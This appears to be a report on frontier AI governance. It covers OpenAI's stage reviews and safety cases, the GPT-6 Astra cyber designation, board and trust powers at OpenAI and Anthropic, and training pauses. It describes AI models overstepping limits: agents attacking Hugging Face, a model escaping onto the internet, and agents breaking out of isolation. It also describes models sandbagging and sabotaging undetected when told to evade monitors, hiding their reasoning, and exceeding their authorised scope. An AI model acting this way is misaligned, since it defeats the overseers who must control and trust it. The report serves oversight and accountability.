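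OpenAI has since added a review at each of three stages. Its post *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. In the research stage, staff train, test and use the model in isolated environments. The model must pass a safety review before employees can use it for practical work, and another before it is released to the public. At each stage, OpenAI evaluates whether the safeguards together are sufficient for what the model can do and what it can access.

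The move to internal deployment deserves its own review because it greatly expands the model's access. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news summary of the post, explains that employees can then let the model use more of the internet, the company's Slack messages, its code and its internal infrastructure. Isolation offers less protection at that point, so the reviewers need better evidence that the model will behave well.

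In the post, OpenAI writes only that these determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board's committee. Under the 2025 framework, by contrast, the group is responsible for assessing every deployment that the framework covers. Stage reviews may now be so frequent that only difficult ones need to reach the group, or OpenAI may have wanted to decide for itself when to involve the group. The 2025 rule still applies to releases within its scope, so the uncertainty about review mainly affects training and internal use.

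The wording also doesn't specify who conducts the review. Since July, OpenAI's safety and research staff have both worked under Mia Glaese. If her staff carry out the stage reviews, she is responsible both for moving the model forward and for deciding whether it may proceed. A compulsory second opinion from the advisory group would help, but the phrase "may be reviewed" does not require one.

### What a safety case adds

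OpenAI's November post also mentions safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe, as a new part of the process. Safety-critical industries have long used them, but *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) calls the debate about using them for frontier AI "nascent".

Unlike a set of good test results, a safety case requires the developer to state a conclusion and show how the evidence supports it. Suppose OpenAI wants to let employees use a new model that has access to the company's code. The main claim might be that the model will not cause serious damage when used this way. Supporting claims might be that the model respects limits on its access and that monitoring would reveal any attempt to exceed them. A reviewer can then challenge a particular step. She might accept that monitoring worked on the previous model but ask why it should work on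 one that is better at hiding its reasoning.

The idea applies well before release. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop as well as deploy, and it counts training and fine-tuning as development. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans*, Anthropic's 2025 policy called for a similar "affirmative case" for models pursuing goals of their own, identifying the most immediate risks and explaining how the company had reduced them to acceptable levels.

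It is hard to tell how rigorous OpenAI's safety cases are. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that structured safety documentation should be a condition of continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be difficult because each new level of AI capability brings unexpected behaviour. Seven weeks later, OpenAI listed safety cases among the processes it had already introduced. The company may have made quick progress, or it may be using the name for documents that would not yet meet the standard it described in September.

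OpenAI announced on 18 August that it would "evolve" its Preparedness Framework to cover safeguards across training and deployment. In late September it was still working out how to codify its new practices, and in early December the current version was apparently still version 2, dated 15 April 2025. The most important additions since then, including the stage reviews, are therefore in blog posts and internal rules, so an employee who thinks a launch has broken the rules has to work out which of these documents applies.

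OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have proposed that every developer show its safeguards are sufficient before crossing each of a series of capability thresholds, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. They suggest measuring capability partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. Perplexity would be easier to compare between companies than expert opinions about hacking. But such a general measure cannot show whether a model is dangerous in a particular field, so it would have to supplement tests like those in the current frameworks.

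### GPT-6 Astra: from "cannot rule out" to release

GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach the highest level of OpenAI's procedure. On the night of 6 August 2026, after several days of tests and expert assessments, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that the model had Critical cyber capability. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, and said that government agencies and selected AI safety organisations would test the model.

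The "cannot rule out" category is useful because waiting for proof would have let work on Astra continue under the old rules while experts tried to build more attacks. By 18 August, OpenAI was requiring its strictest security measures for work on Astra, and much of that work was still on hold. Training and tests that met the new requirements continued.

OpenAI made the Critical designation on 1 September. As evidence, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) first cites the model's perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen some of the answers in training, staff built a second test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did much better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two previously unknown flaws during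 it.

Experts then had Astra attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In the browser, it built an attack that escaped the protective sandbox and ran commands on the computer when someone opened a file. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user's account full control.

This is strong evidence, though the published examples do not quite match the definition. The threshold refers to flaws of all severity levels in "many" hardened critical systems, while OpenAI described successful attacks on one browser and one operating system. The company used its judgement and erred on the side of caution. A developer that wanted to avoid the designation could have pointed to the word "many" and asked for more tests.

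In the same announcement, OpenAI declared Astra's safeguards sufficient for release. It gave two main kinds of evidence:

- On misuse, Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to get round its cyber restrictions, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one attempt in twelve still got past the model itself, leaving other safeguards to stop it.
- On unauthorised action, OpenAI built tests based on the Hugging Face incident, giving models extremely hard tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried this in 56% of the tests. Astra never did.

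OpenAI released Astra broadly two days later, on 3 September, but restricted its strongest cyber functions. Only a small group of testers could initially use it for advanced cybersecurity work, with wider access for defenders to follow through a programme called Daybreak Blue. In the framework's terms, OpenAI was relying on trust in particular users where it did not want to rely on refusals alone. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) also reported OpenAI's warning that the safeguards might mistakenly flag legitimate work.

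The release announcement also contained one piece of contrary evidence. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. It had more control over its written reasoning and was less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected too.

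OpenAI replied that these results came mostly from tests in which it had instructed the model to hide, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than its predecessor. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, monitors flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour about half as often. This reply is reasonable, but if Astra is better at concealing misbehaviour, that could partly explain why it was flagged less. The tests in which Astra declined to cheat are less affected by this problem because they measured what it did, although it could have behaved well because it recognised the test.

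Whether OpenAI followed its own rule for Critical models in the 25 days between the first warning and the designation is open to interpretation. The rule required OpenAI to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards, but the company halted only part of the development. In its favour, Astra was not yet officially Critical, and the stricter security requirements could count as the specification of safeguards. However, according to the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI had treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule out that they were, and the Preparedness Framework sets out detailed safeguards only for High models. OpenAI had also written in 2025 that it expected to update the Preparedness Framework before any model became Critical.

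The partial halt was probably a sensible safety measure, since it let alignment and safety work continue under tighter security. But OpenAI designated Astra as Critical and declared its safeguards sufficient on the same day, so the halt rule never clearly applied. A company can always keep the rule from clearly applying by leaving a model in the "cannot rule out" category until the safeguards are ready. The rule would be stronger if it took effect at the first serious warning.

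### GPT-6.1 Astra: a model that OpenAI held back

The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). In its November post, OpenAI gave the model as an example of one it was holding back that needed more time to meet its safety standards.

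This was a different kind of decision from the one about Astra. OpenAI's capability thresholds concern what a model can do, and a model can be well below all of them and still go beyond the limits of its task. The Preparedness Framework treats staying within instructions only as one of several arguments that a dangerous model is under control. For GPT-6.1 Astra, failing to do so seems to have been enough on its own to stop a release.

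OpenAI had praised Astra for this same quality, staying within scope, only weeks before. The later model may have behaved worse, which would mean that further training had damaged something OpenAI thought it had improved. Or it may have behaved about as well but faced a higher standard, since OpenAI had been asking for stronger evidence of alignment since August. In that case, Astra itself might not have passed if it had been assessed a few weeks later.

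Shelving a release does not by itself stop employees from using the model. OpenAI had introduced an alignment test that Astra and similar models must pass before internal use. For a model whose fault is exceeding its authority, this earlier decision about internal use may matter more than the decision about public release.

### What could outsiders check?

Customers could confirm that OpenAI had released Astra and restricted its advanced cyber functions. Outside researchers could attack the public version and measure how often they succeeded, but they could not reproduce the 91.5% figure without OpenAI's set of attacks. The two previously unknown flaws offered a better check on Astra's abilities, because OpenAI was reporting them to the maintainers of the affected software, who could verify whether the flaws were real.

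The evidence that Astra would behave well was much harder for outsiders to test. The cheating tests and the simulation of coding tasks took place inside OpenAI, and the simulation used the company's own internal work. OpenAI released neither GPT-6.1 Astra nor an accompanying system card. Outsiders could see that OpenAI had given up a release, which costs money and so gives the decision some credibility, but they could not tell how badly the model had done.

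Outsiders also could not see how the people in charge reached their decisions. OpenAI's four posts about Astra between 7 August and 3 September use "we" throughout and never mention the Safety Advisory Group. They do not reveal what the group recommended, whether anyone disagreed, or who accepted the remaining risk. The Frontier Governance Framework requires a written justification for accepting a model's risks, including foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. Publishing even a shortened version of it would let outsiders see what OpenAI thought could go wrong.

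Future decisions may be easier to examine because OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors on 16 November, too late for either Astra decision. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will study alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, while Transluce will look for gaps in the alignment tests that follow initial training. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI as saying that this work will complement its safety cases. For instance, Apollo Research will examine the claim that OpenAI's models have not tried to subvert safeguards during internal use, a claim that a safety case for internal deployment would need to support.

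## Can a board, trust or auditor inside the company overrule its management?

Directors can legally dismiss a company's chief executive, but to stop the launch of a dangerous model they also need formal power over that decision and information early enough to act on it. Their decision then has to stand, and they have to keep their seats after making it. In November 2023 OpenAI's board had the formal power to dismiss its chief executive but lacked much of the information. The dismissal was reversed within days, and most of the directors who had voted for it lost their seats.

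### OpenAI

On 17 November 2023, four directors of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor. They had a financial motive as well as loyalty, because the crisis endangered a planned sale of their shares. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors lost their seats.

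Formally, nobody could overrule the four OpenAI directors who dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, since investors had no vote on who sat on the board. But the directors were poorly informed about the company. Helen Toner, one of the four, later said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. The directors also gave employees no detailed reason for the dismissal, which probably made it harder to win support.

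OpenAI has since created a power that would be easier to use. It formed the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, at first with Altman as a member. That September it made the committee independent of management, under the computer scientist Zico Kolter, and gave it authority to delay a release until OpenAI had dealt with the safety concerns. Delaying a model by a month does not force employees to choose between the board and the chief executive, so the committee is more likely to survive a confrontation than the 2023 board was.

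In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance a stated public purpose against shareholders' returns. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, took about 26% of the new company, OpenAI Group, and kept the right to appoint and remove its directors. The attorneys general of Delaware and California could have challenged the deal because they oversee charities. They let it go ahead on broadly similar conditions:

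- On safety and security, OpenAI Group's directors must consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests.
- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation. It can demand stronger safeguards and can halt a release, even one that OpenAI's own rules would permit.
- The committee's chair sits on the Foundation's board but not on OpenAI Group's, whose meetings he can attend as an observer.
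- OpenAI must give the attorneys general advance notice of major changes to its governance.

This is the most direct power over a launch that any body outside management holds at the five companies, and Kolter's right to attend meetings should help him learn of problems in time. However, when the deal closed, the Foundation's other directors also sat on OpenAI Group's board. If the committee and the company disagreed, most of the people judging the dispute would already have taken part in it as company directors. Delaware gave the Foundation a year to have at least two directors, including Kolter, who did not sit on both boards.

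The committee also depends on OpenAI's staff for evidence about the models. If it sees test results only in managers' summaries, it might not learn of a reason to use its right to halt a release. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra doesn't settle whether the committee would overrule management, because press accounts and OpenAI's own post describe it as the company's decision.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

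Anthropic's founders gave a separate trust the power to elect and remove most of the company's directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that they did this because the directors of a public benefit corporation like Anthropic may put the public ahead of profit, but the public has no way to make them, since only shareholders can elect, remove or sue directors. The Trust is meant to provide the pressure that the public can't. It holds its power through one special share, which pays nothing.

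Anthropic designed the Trust for five trustees. When it announced that Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve, was joining, it named four: Bernanke, Neil Buddy Shah, Richard Fontaine and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar. Shah, who chairs the Trust, works in global health, and the others have experience in economics, national security and law. The trustees own no shares in Anthropic and are paid only for their time. They choose new trustees after consulting the company, so management can influence the choice but has no vote.

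None of the four trustees is mainly an AI safety researcher. Paul Christiano, one of the original trustees, is a safety researcher, but he is no longer a trustee. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Bernanke knows a lot about running an institution in a crisis, but that doesn't equip him to judge whether an isolation test was any good. Trustees can choose directors without this technical knowledge as long as someone other than management can advise them.

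The board's safety and risk committee is an obvious place for such advice. *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), a Reuters report in The Standard, lists its members as Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Narasimhan at least has long experience of deciding whether the evidence that a product is safe is good enough to sell it. But neither man is an AI specialist, so they too need technical help.

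The Trust has a right to advance notice of some major actions. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the examples of transferring a sufficiently capable model and transferring a majority of the company's shares. Advance notice would help in a sale or takeover, but it would be less useful in the more likely emergency, where a manager wants to release a model after poor test results.

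Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, describes the Trust as opaque but able to stop company decisions. If it can, it has to work through the directors. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that, under the prospectus, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. They also cannot dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, themselves, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. They would have to elect directors willing to do so.

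### Does the Trust really choose four of the seven directors?

The Trust seems to have a free choice of only three of Anthropic's seven directors, although most summaries say it elects four. Under the arrangements for the stock market listing, other shareholders elect three more, and the founders control that vote. The Trust nominates the seventh director, who may hold the deciding vote. Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports that the board's nominating committee must consent to this director's appointment or removal, and that the founders will probably control the committee. Head Topics republishes other outlets' news, so this is not ideal evidence, but thezvi also notes that one of the Trust's seats is "trickier" than the rest.

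A Nasdaq exemption has helped to give one of Anthropic's founders a say over the Trust's fourth seat. The exchange normally requires a company to have an independent nominating committee, but exempts "controlled" companies. Anthropic counts as one because the Trust has so much power over the board. According to The Standard, the company is using the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, who is Dario's sister, on the committee.

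A seventh director whom neither side can install or remove alone might be the most independent person on the board, but the seat could be left empty. In early October 2026, before the listing, one of the Trust's four seats had been vacant since Jay Kreps resigned in May, according to loops. The Trust's three remaining directors were Narasimhan, Liddell and Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix. The two Amodeis and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors had elected, held the other three seats. The chief executive had the casting vote in a tie unless he had a conflict of interest, so the Trust had no working majority during those months. The Trust could have fixed that by filling the seat, whereas now the founders' committee could apparently delay an appointment indefinitely.

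### What did the listing change?

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The company now has five classes of share. Only one was for sale (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The table combines accounts by NDTV Profit and thezvi.

| Class | Main holders | Voting rights | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
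| A | Public investors | One vote per share | Yes |
| N | Google, Amazon and a public benefit fund | Generally none | Yes |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes most directors | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% on general matters, including elections for the other directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain matters only | No |

The founders own only about 10% of Anthropic, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). They would keep their 50.1% of the votes even if the company issued many more Class A shares. A majority of the founders decides how to cast these votes. If they can't agree, the votes are generally split in the same proportions as those of the Class A shareholders, according to Popular AI. Public investors could therefore decide a vote only if the founders disagreed.

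This protects Anthropic from investors who might want to replace the board with one that releases models faster. It also protects Dario Amodei, because he and his sister are two of the seven people who control the founders' votes.

The listing has given employees more money to lose if the Trust's directors overrule management. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day. Most existing shareholders must wait up to 180 days to sell the rest. If the board shelved a popular model or dismissed the chief executive during that period, employees' shares could lose value before they were allowed to sell them. OpenAI's employees had a similar financial interest in Altman's return in 2023.

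Anthropic's employees may also be able to help overrule the Trust by voting, whereas OpenAI's leaders and staff defeated their board by threatening to resign. When Anthropic set up the Trust, it expected that most changes would need the trustees' agreement, but it included "failsafe" provisions that let a large enough supermajority of shareholders change the Trust and its powers without that agreement. The required majority was to rise as the Trust gained power. On thezvi's reading of the prospectus, the founders and employees together can now overrule the Trust.

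Employees might not side with the founders. According to thezvi, their special votes are almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity, so the people with the most votes may care less than their colleagues about the share price. It is still odd to let management and staff remove a body that exists to check management. The trust agreement presumably contains the exact rules, but it was not public in early October, and loops argued that Anthropic should publish it.

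The Trust should become stronger once enough founders have left and their special share has lapsed. The Standard reports that the board will then split into three groups serving three-year terms, so that shareholders cannot replace all their directors at once. But thezvi expects this change to come well after the period in which Anthropic foresees the most dramatic advances in AI. During that period the Trust will share control with the founders.

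### Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have nothing comparable to the Trust or to OpenAI's Foundation. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, comes closest because its controlling shareholders are not its managers. Larry Page and Sergey Brin stopped running the company in 2019 but still hold a little over half of the votes. They could overrule the management on a question of safety if they heard about it and wanted to, but nothing obliges them to find out or to act.

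Mark Zuckerberg is Meta's chief executive and holds roughly 60% of its shareholder votes. The directors could dismiss him, but he could then replace them. Ordinary shareholders can do even less. *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, a Reuters report published in The Straits Times, says that activist shareholders tried for years to raise children's safety at Meta's annual meetings while the company resisted. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety.

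xAI belongs to SpaceX, which went public in June 2026 in a share sale that concentrated power in Elon Musk's hands. The Straits Times contrasts this with Anthropic, where seven people share the founders' votes. A director at SpaceX who wanted to stop Musk releasing a model would have much the same problem as one at Meta.

Giving ordinary shareholders control might not make any of these companies safer. The activists at Meta saw a danger that management was slow to deal with, but most people buy shares to make money, and a company earns nothing from a model while its release is delayed.

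### What have companies promised in writing?

Other companies could copy parts of these arrangements into their safety frameworks, but most have written very little about who checks management. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by Lily Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, is the fullest comparison of these frameworks and covers 12 companies. Its 65 criteria cover four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. It scores firm promises higher than phrases such as "may consider".

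| Company | Overall score | Governance score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% |
| Median | 18% | 20% |

A company that matched the best practice in the group on every criterion would score 54% overall and 75% on governance. The typical company falls furthest short of this standard in governance. That is mildly encouraging, because closing the gap would need no scientific breakthrough, and a company could start by copying its competitors' rules.

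The median score for having a senior executive dedicated to risk was zero. Anthropic got 75% for its Responsible Scaling Officer, while G42, Cohere and Microsoft got 25% each for mentioning a related role. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit. Stelling and colleagues also found it often unclear who could make or veto the final decision on major steps such as pausing development.

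The governance score also covered board oversight, but the researchers looked only at the frameworks. The attorneys general's conditions for OpenAI and the rules of Anthropic's Trust are in other documents, so they would have added little or nothing to those companies' scores. The scores therefore measure the frameworks' contents more than who holds power.

Stelling and colleagues state that a company may do more than its published documents describe, or fail to do what it has promised in them. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without a model card, although its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results. A company also gets credit under their method for having a process, even a badly designed one. SaferAI helped G42 write the framework that came third, which is a reason for some caution about that result.

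The highest score in the study went to version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which is no longer in force. OpenAI's framework has apparently not changed since the researchers scored it, and the company's newer stage reviews are in other documents.

### How would internal audit work?

Internal audit could give directors information that doesn't come from the managers they oversee. Most listed companies and banks already have it. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign it to assign responsibility for checking their risk management and to report the results to the board or an equivalent body, but lets them choose who does the checking. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes how an AI developer might set one up.

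A chief audit executive would identify the company's most serious risks and propose a plan of audits, which the board would approve. Her team could examine three kinds of control:

- Audits of models test, for example, whether evaluations reveal dangerous abilities and whether filters block harmful answers. They give the most direct evidence about the danger, but they need scarce specialists, can slow a release, and go out of date quickly as people find new ways round the safeguards.
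- Audits of systems cover things like access to unreleased models, monitoring and the protection of weights. Ordinary security auditors have many of the necessary skills.
- Audits of governance check who approves a release, how staff report a concern to senior people, and whether anyone can override the process. These are the cheapest, and their findings stay valid for longest.

Auditors might ask a governance question, such as whether employees used any new model for practical work before its safety review was complete. To answer it, they would need all four kinds of audit information that Gomez and colleagues distinguish.

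| Kind of information | Evidence for this question |
|---|---|
| Structural | The rule on who must approve internal use, and which models it covers |
| Procedural | The dated approval for each model, with any objections |
| Operational | Interviews with reviewers and engineers, and records of exceptions |
| Technical | Access logs showing when employees first used each model |

The auditors should take their list of models from the access logs rather than the safety team's files. A model that skipped its review would probably be missing from those files, so an auditor who relied on them could find an approval for every model listed and still miss the unreviewed one. If the auditors found that employees had used three of 20 models before approval, the board would learn that people could get round the review, and the directors could ask management who had allowed it. The finding would not prove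 that any of the three models was dangerous.

Auditors can check more if they can read logs, code and test results, but giving more people access also increases the risk that a company's secrets will leak. Gomez and colleagues suggest giving auditors different levels of access, limiting how long access lasts, or having them work in a secure room. They also see advantages in combining an internal head of audit with outside specialists. The internal head could see the most sensitive material, while the specialists would add expertise and some independence. A fully outsourced team would be more independent, but more of the company's secrets would have to be shared with outsiders.

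Another problem is how often to audit. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days, so a company could release three between annual audits. Auditing every release would produce more current evidence but take up more of the engineers' and safety staff's time. A sensible compromise is to check governance once a year and the fast-changing safeguards more often.

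The proposal compares possible designs but does not report testing any of them at an AI developer. Gomez and colleagues also repeat an earlier warning by Jonas Schuett, who doubted auditors' ability to stay independent in fast-moving companies run by their founders. An auditor cannot stop a release herself. She can only report to the directors, whom the chief executive can replace at Meta and SpaceX.

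## What happens when safety work and the launch schedule conflict?

Between 2023 and 2025, the best-documented conflicts between safety work and launches at OpenAI mostly ended with safety staff getting less computing power than the company had promised, or less time than they were used to. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all held back something valuable for safety reasons. However, most of the training pauses came after the companies' own agents had broken into somebody's systems, and OpenAI restarted its main training runs within weeks.

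### What safety work and launches compete for

The most obvious conflict is over time. Testers want as much time as possible with the final version of a model, while engineers want to keep improving it until the last moment. Each extra day of improvement either takes a day from testing or delays the launch.

Computing power is also scarce, and a processor that is testing a model for deception can't train the next model or serve customers at the same time. Engineers are just as hard to share, because the people who know how to isolate a training run are often the ones who keep training runs going. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's staff went through the halted research jobs one by one to decide which could safely resume. Leaders have less attention to give an ambiguous test result in the week before a launch, when they are also dealing with a dozen problems that are definitely real.

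One kind of safety work can also delay another. At the Black Hat security conference in early August 2026, OpenAI's technical staff said the company had slowed its testing while it upgraded its security, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Many tests for dangerous abilities let a model run code, so they need a secure environment as much as training does. OpenAI therefore moved safety and alignment work into the new environments first.

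A rival's launch makes delay more expensive. While a company's current model is the best available, postponing its successor by a month costs relatively little, because customers have no better alternative. Once a rival releases a better model, the company can also lose existing customers with each week of delay. The executive who has to decide is then under more commercial pressure to launch, even though the evidence about the successor's safety hasn't changed.

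In July 2025, Sam Altman indefinitely postponed an OpenAI model that anyone would be able to download and run. He wanted more safety tests because nobody can recall a model's weights after publishing them. On the same day, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2, a downloadable model that beat OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on several coding tests, according to the Greek site Liberal, citing TechCrunch. OpenAI released its own model in early August. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also lets the company change its safety rules in response to a competitor's release.

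### Promised computing power and shorter tests

In July 2023 OpenAI promised its Superalignment team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. Fortune reported in 2024 that the team never received it and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for processors. The promise was vague enough to make refusal easy, since it could have meant 5% a year or almost nothing until the fourth year. Because the amount was fixed in 2023, it also became a smaller share of OpenAI's computing power as the company bought more.

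Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, supported the main point when he resigned in May 2024. He wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get computing power. His disagreements with OpenAI's leadership, which had gone on for some time, may have biased his account, but he was one of the few people who knew what the team had asked for and what it got.

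The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had similarly cut testing time, giving staff and outside groups days to evaluate its newest models instead of the months they had previously had. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that testers had six months to evaluate it and found some of its dangerous abilities only after two months.

OpenAI's defence was that it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation. It made the same case when it announced its revised Preparedness Framework that month, describing a growing set of automated tests that could keep up with more frequent improvements to its models. This defence is reasonable for tests that a computer can run and mark overnight. Automation helps less with the abilities that GPT-4's testers took two months to find, because nobody can automate a test for something they haven't thought of yet.

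The total hours spent on testing are a poor measure of how many days the testing lasted. OpenAI said that internal and outside testers had spent about 5,000 hours attacking GPT-5 before its release in August 2025. A team of 125 people could do that in one ordinary working week, while a dozen would need more than two months. SC Media's *GPT-5 jailbreaks reported despite OpenAI’s new safety-training method* reported that at least three groups claimed to have got round the model's restrictions within a day of release. Two of them obtained instructions for a Molotov cocktail, which is embarrassing but much less dangerous than help with biological weapons, the main concern of safety frameworks.

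The evidence for 2026 is more limited. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra 27 days after its first public warning about the model. That is longer than the testing periods reported in 2025 and much shorter than GPT-4's six months, but it does not measure testing time, because OpenAI spent part of the period building safeguards and some tests had begun earlier. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* post describes the tests in detail but does not mention how long anyone had with the finished model, so it is unclear whether testers now get more time than in 2025.

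### What companies stopped in 2026

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI first stopped its research clusters from running frontier models in any job that could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and put its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold on 1 September.

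Other research and work on customer products continued, according to Fortune (2026). ChatGPT continued to earn money throughout. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figure. Outsiders can't calculate the cost by pricing the processors as if they were idle, because OpenAI may have used them for other work.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack*, an AFP report, described the largest run as the one that would produce Astra. But OpenAI later wrote that the larger runs it had held back were for future versions of Astra. The longest pause therefore mainly affected models further from release, and Astra came out six days after the largest run restarted. OpenAI also delayed parts of Astra's development and release, but it is easier to postpone a model that customers aren't yet expecting.

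Fortune called this the first time OpenAI had paused aspects of AI development over safety concerns. That seems right for training, but OpenAI had already paused the internal deployment of a model designed to work for long periods. In July 2026 the company explained that such a model could learn what an approval system misses and reach a forbidden result through a series of steps that each looked acceptable. OpenAI rebuilt the safeguards to examine the whole series.

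Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice-president of research and safety, said in remarks quoted by Business Today that during the August pause, researchers could not continue their work until it met the new requirements, however long that took. This rule gives the researchers who are waiting a strong reason to help build safeguards they might otherwise leave to the safety team. It also gives them a reason to argue that the safeguards are already good enough, so someone else should decide whether they are.

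OpenAI's next pause began on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes a statement in which the company confirmed that it had resumed reinforcement learning and the internal use of its frontier models on 1 October.

OpenAI used those 11 days to have teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in how OpenAI had set up its own services, and used them to escape isolation, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI said it found no route that agents could easily exploit while also hiding from its monitors.

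The social scientist Gina Neff dismissed the August pause as "safety by press release", according to tbreak. The September results are good evidence against the suggestion that OpenAI's pauses were only for show. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that one of the flaws was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, and that Brotli's developers had since published a record of it. Outsiders can therefore confirm that the exercise found at least one real problem.

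The same results reflect badly on the decision to restart in August. OpenAI had resumed its largest run under requirements it considered strict enough, and about three weeks later a model got out onto the internet. Outsiders also have limited assurance about OpenAI's fixes. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had found separate weaknesses, including a way for agents to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this when they published their findings on 22 October.

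Anthropic delayed some work for safety reasons. It reported in a post on 31 August that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. It also moved about 150 engineers off product work. Moving the engineers is probably the more telling decision, because it slows products that customers are waiting for, while pausing the environments mainly slows research. Mark Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, but outsiders can't examine the decision to check his account.

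A company can also release a restricted version of a model instead of delaying it. In June Anthropic launched a safer version of Mythos, its most capable model for cyber work. Dianne Penn, who leads product management for Anthropic's research and labs, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative". A restricted launch lets the product team keep its date only if the restrictions work, and testers still need time to check that.

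### Did the pauses come before or after harm?

Most pauses in training came after a model had got into systems it should not have reached, whereas developers more often made decisions about releases before that happened.

| What the company held back | When | What had already happened |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on models meant for release, and its largest planned run | Two weeks for the first; until 28 August for the second | Agents had attacked Hugging Face |
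| OpenAI: Astra work that did not meet stricter security rules | From 7 August | Tests suggested Critical cyber capability; Astra had not taken part in the attack |
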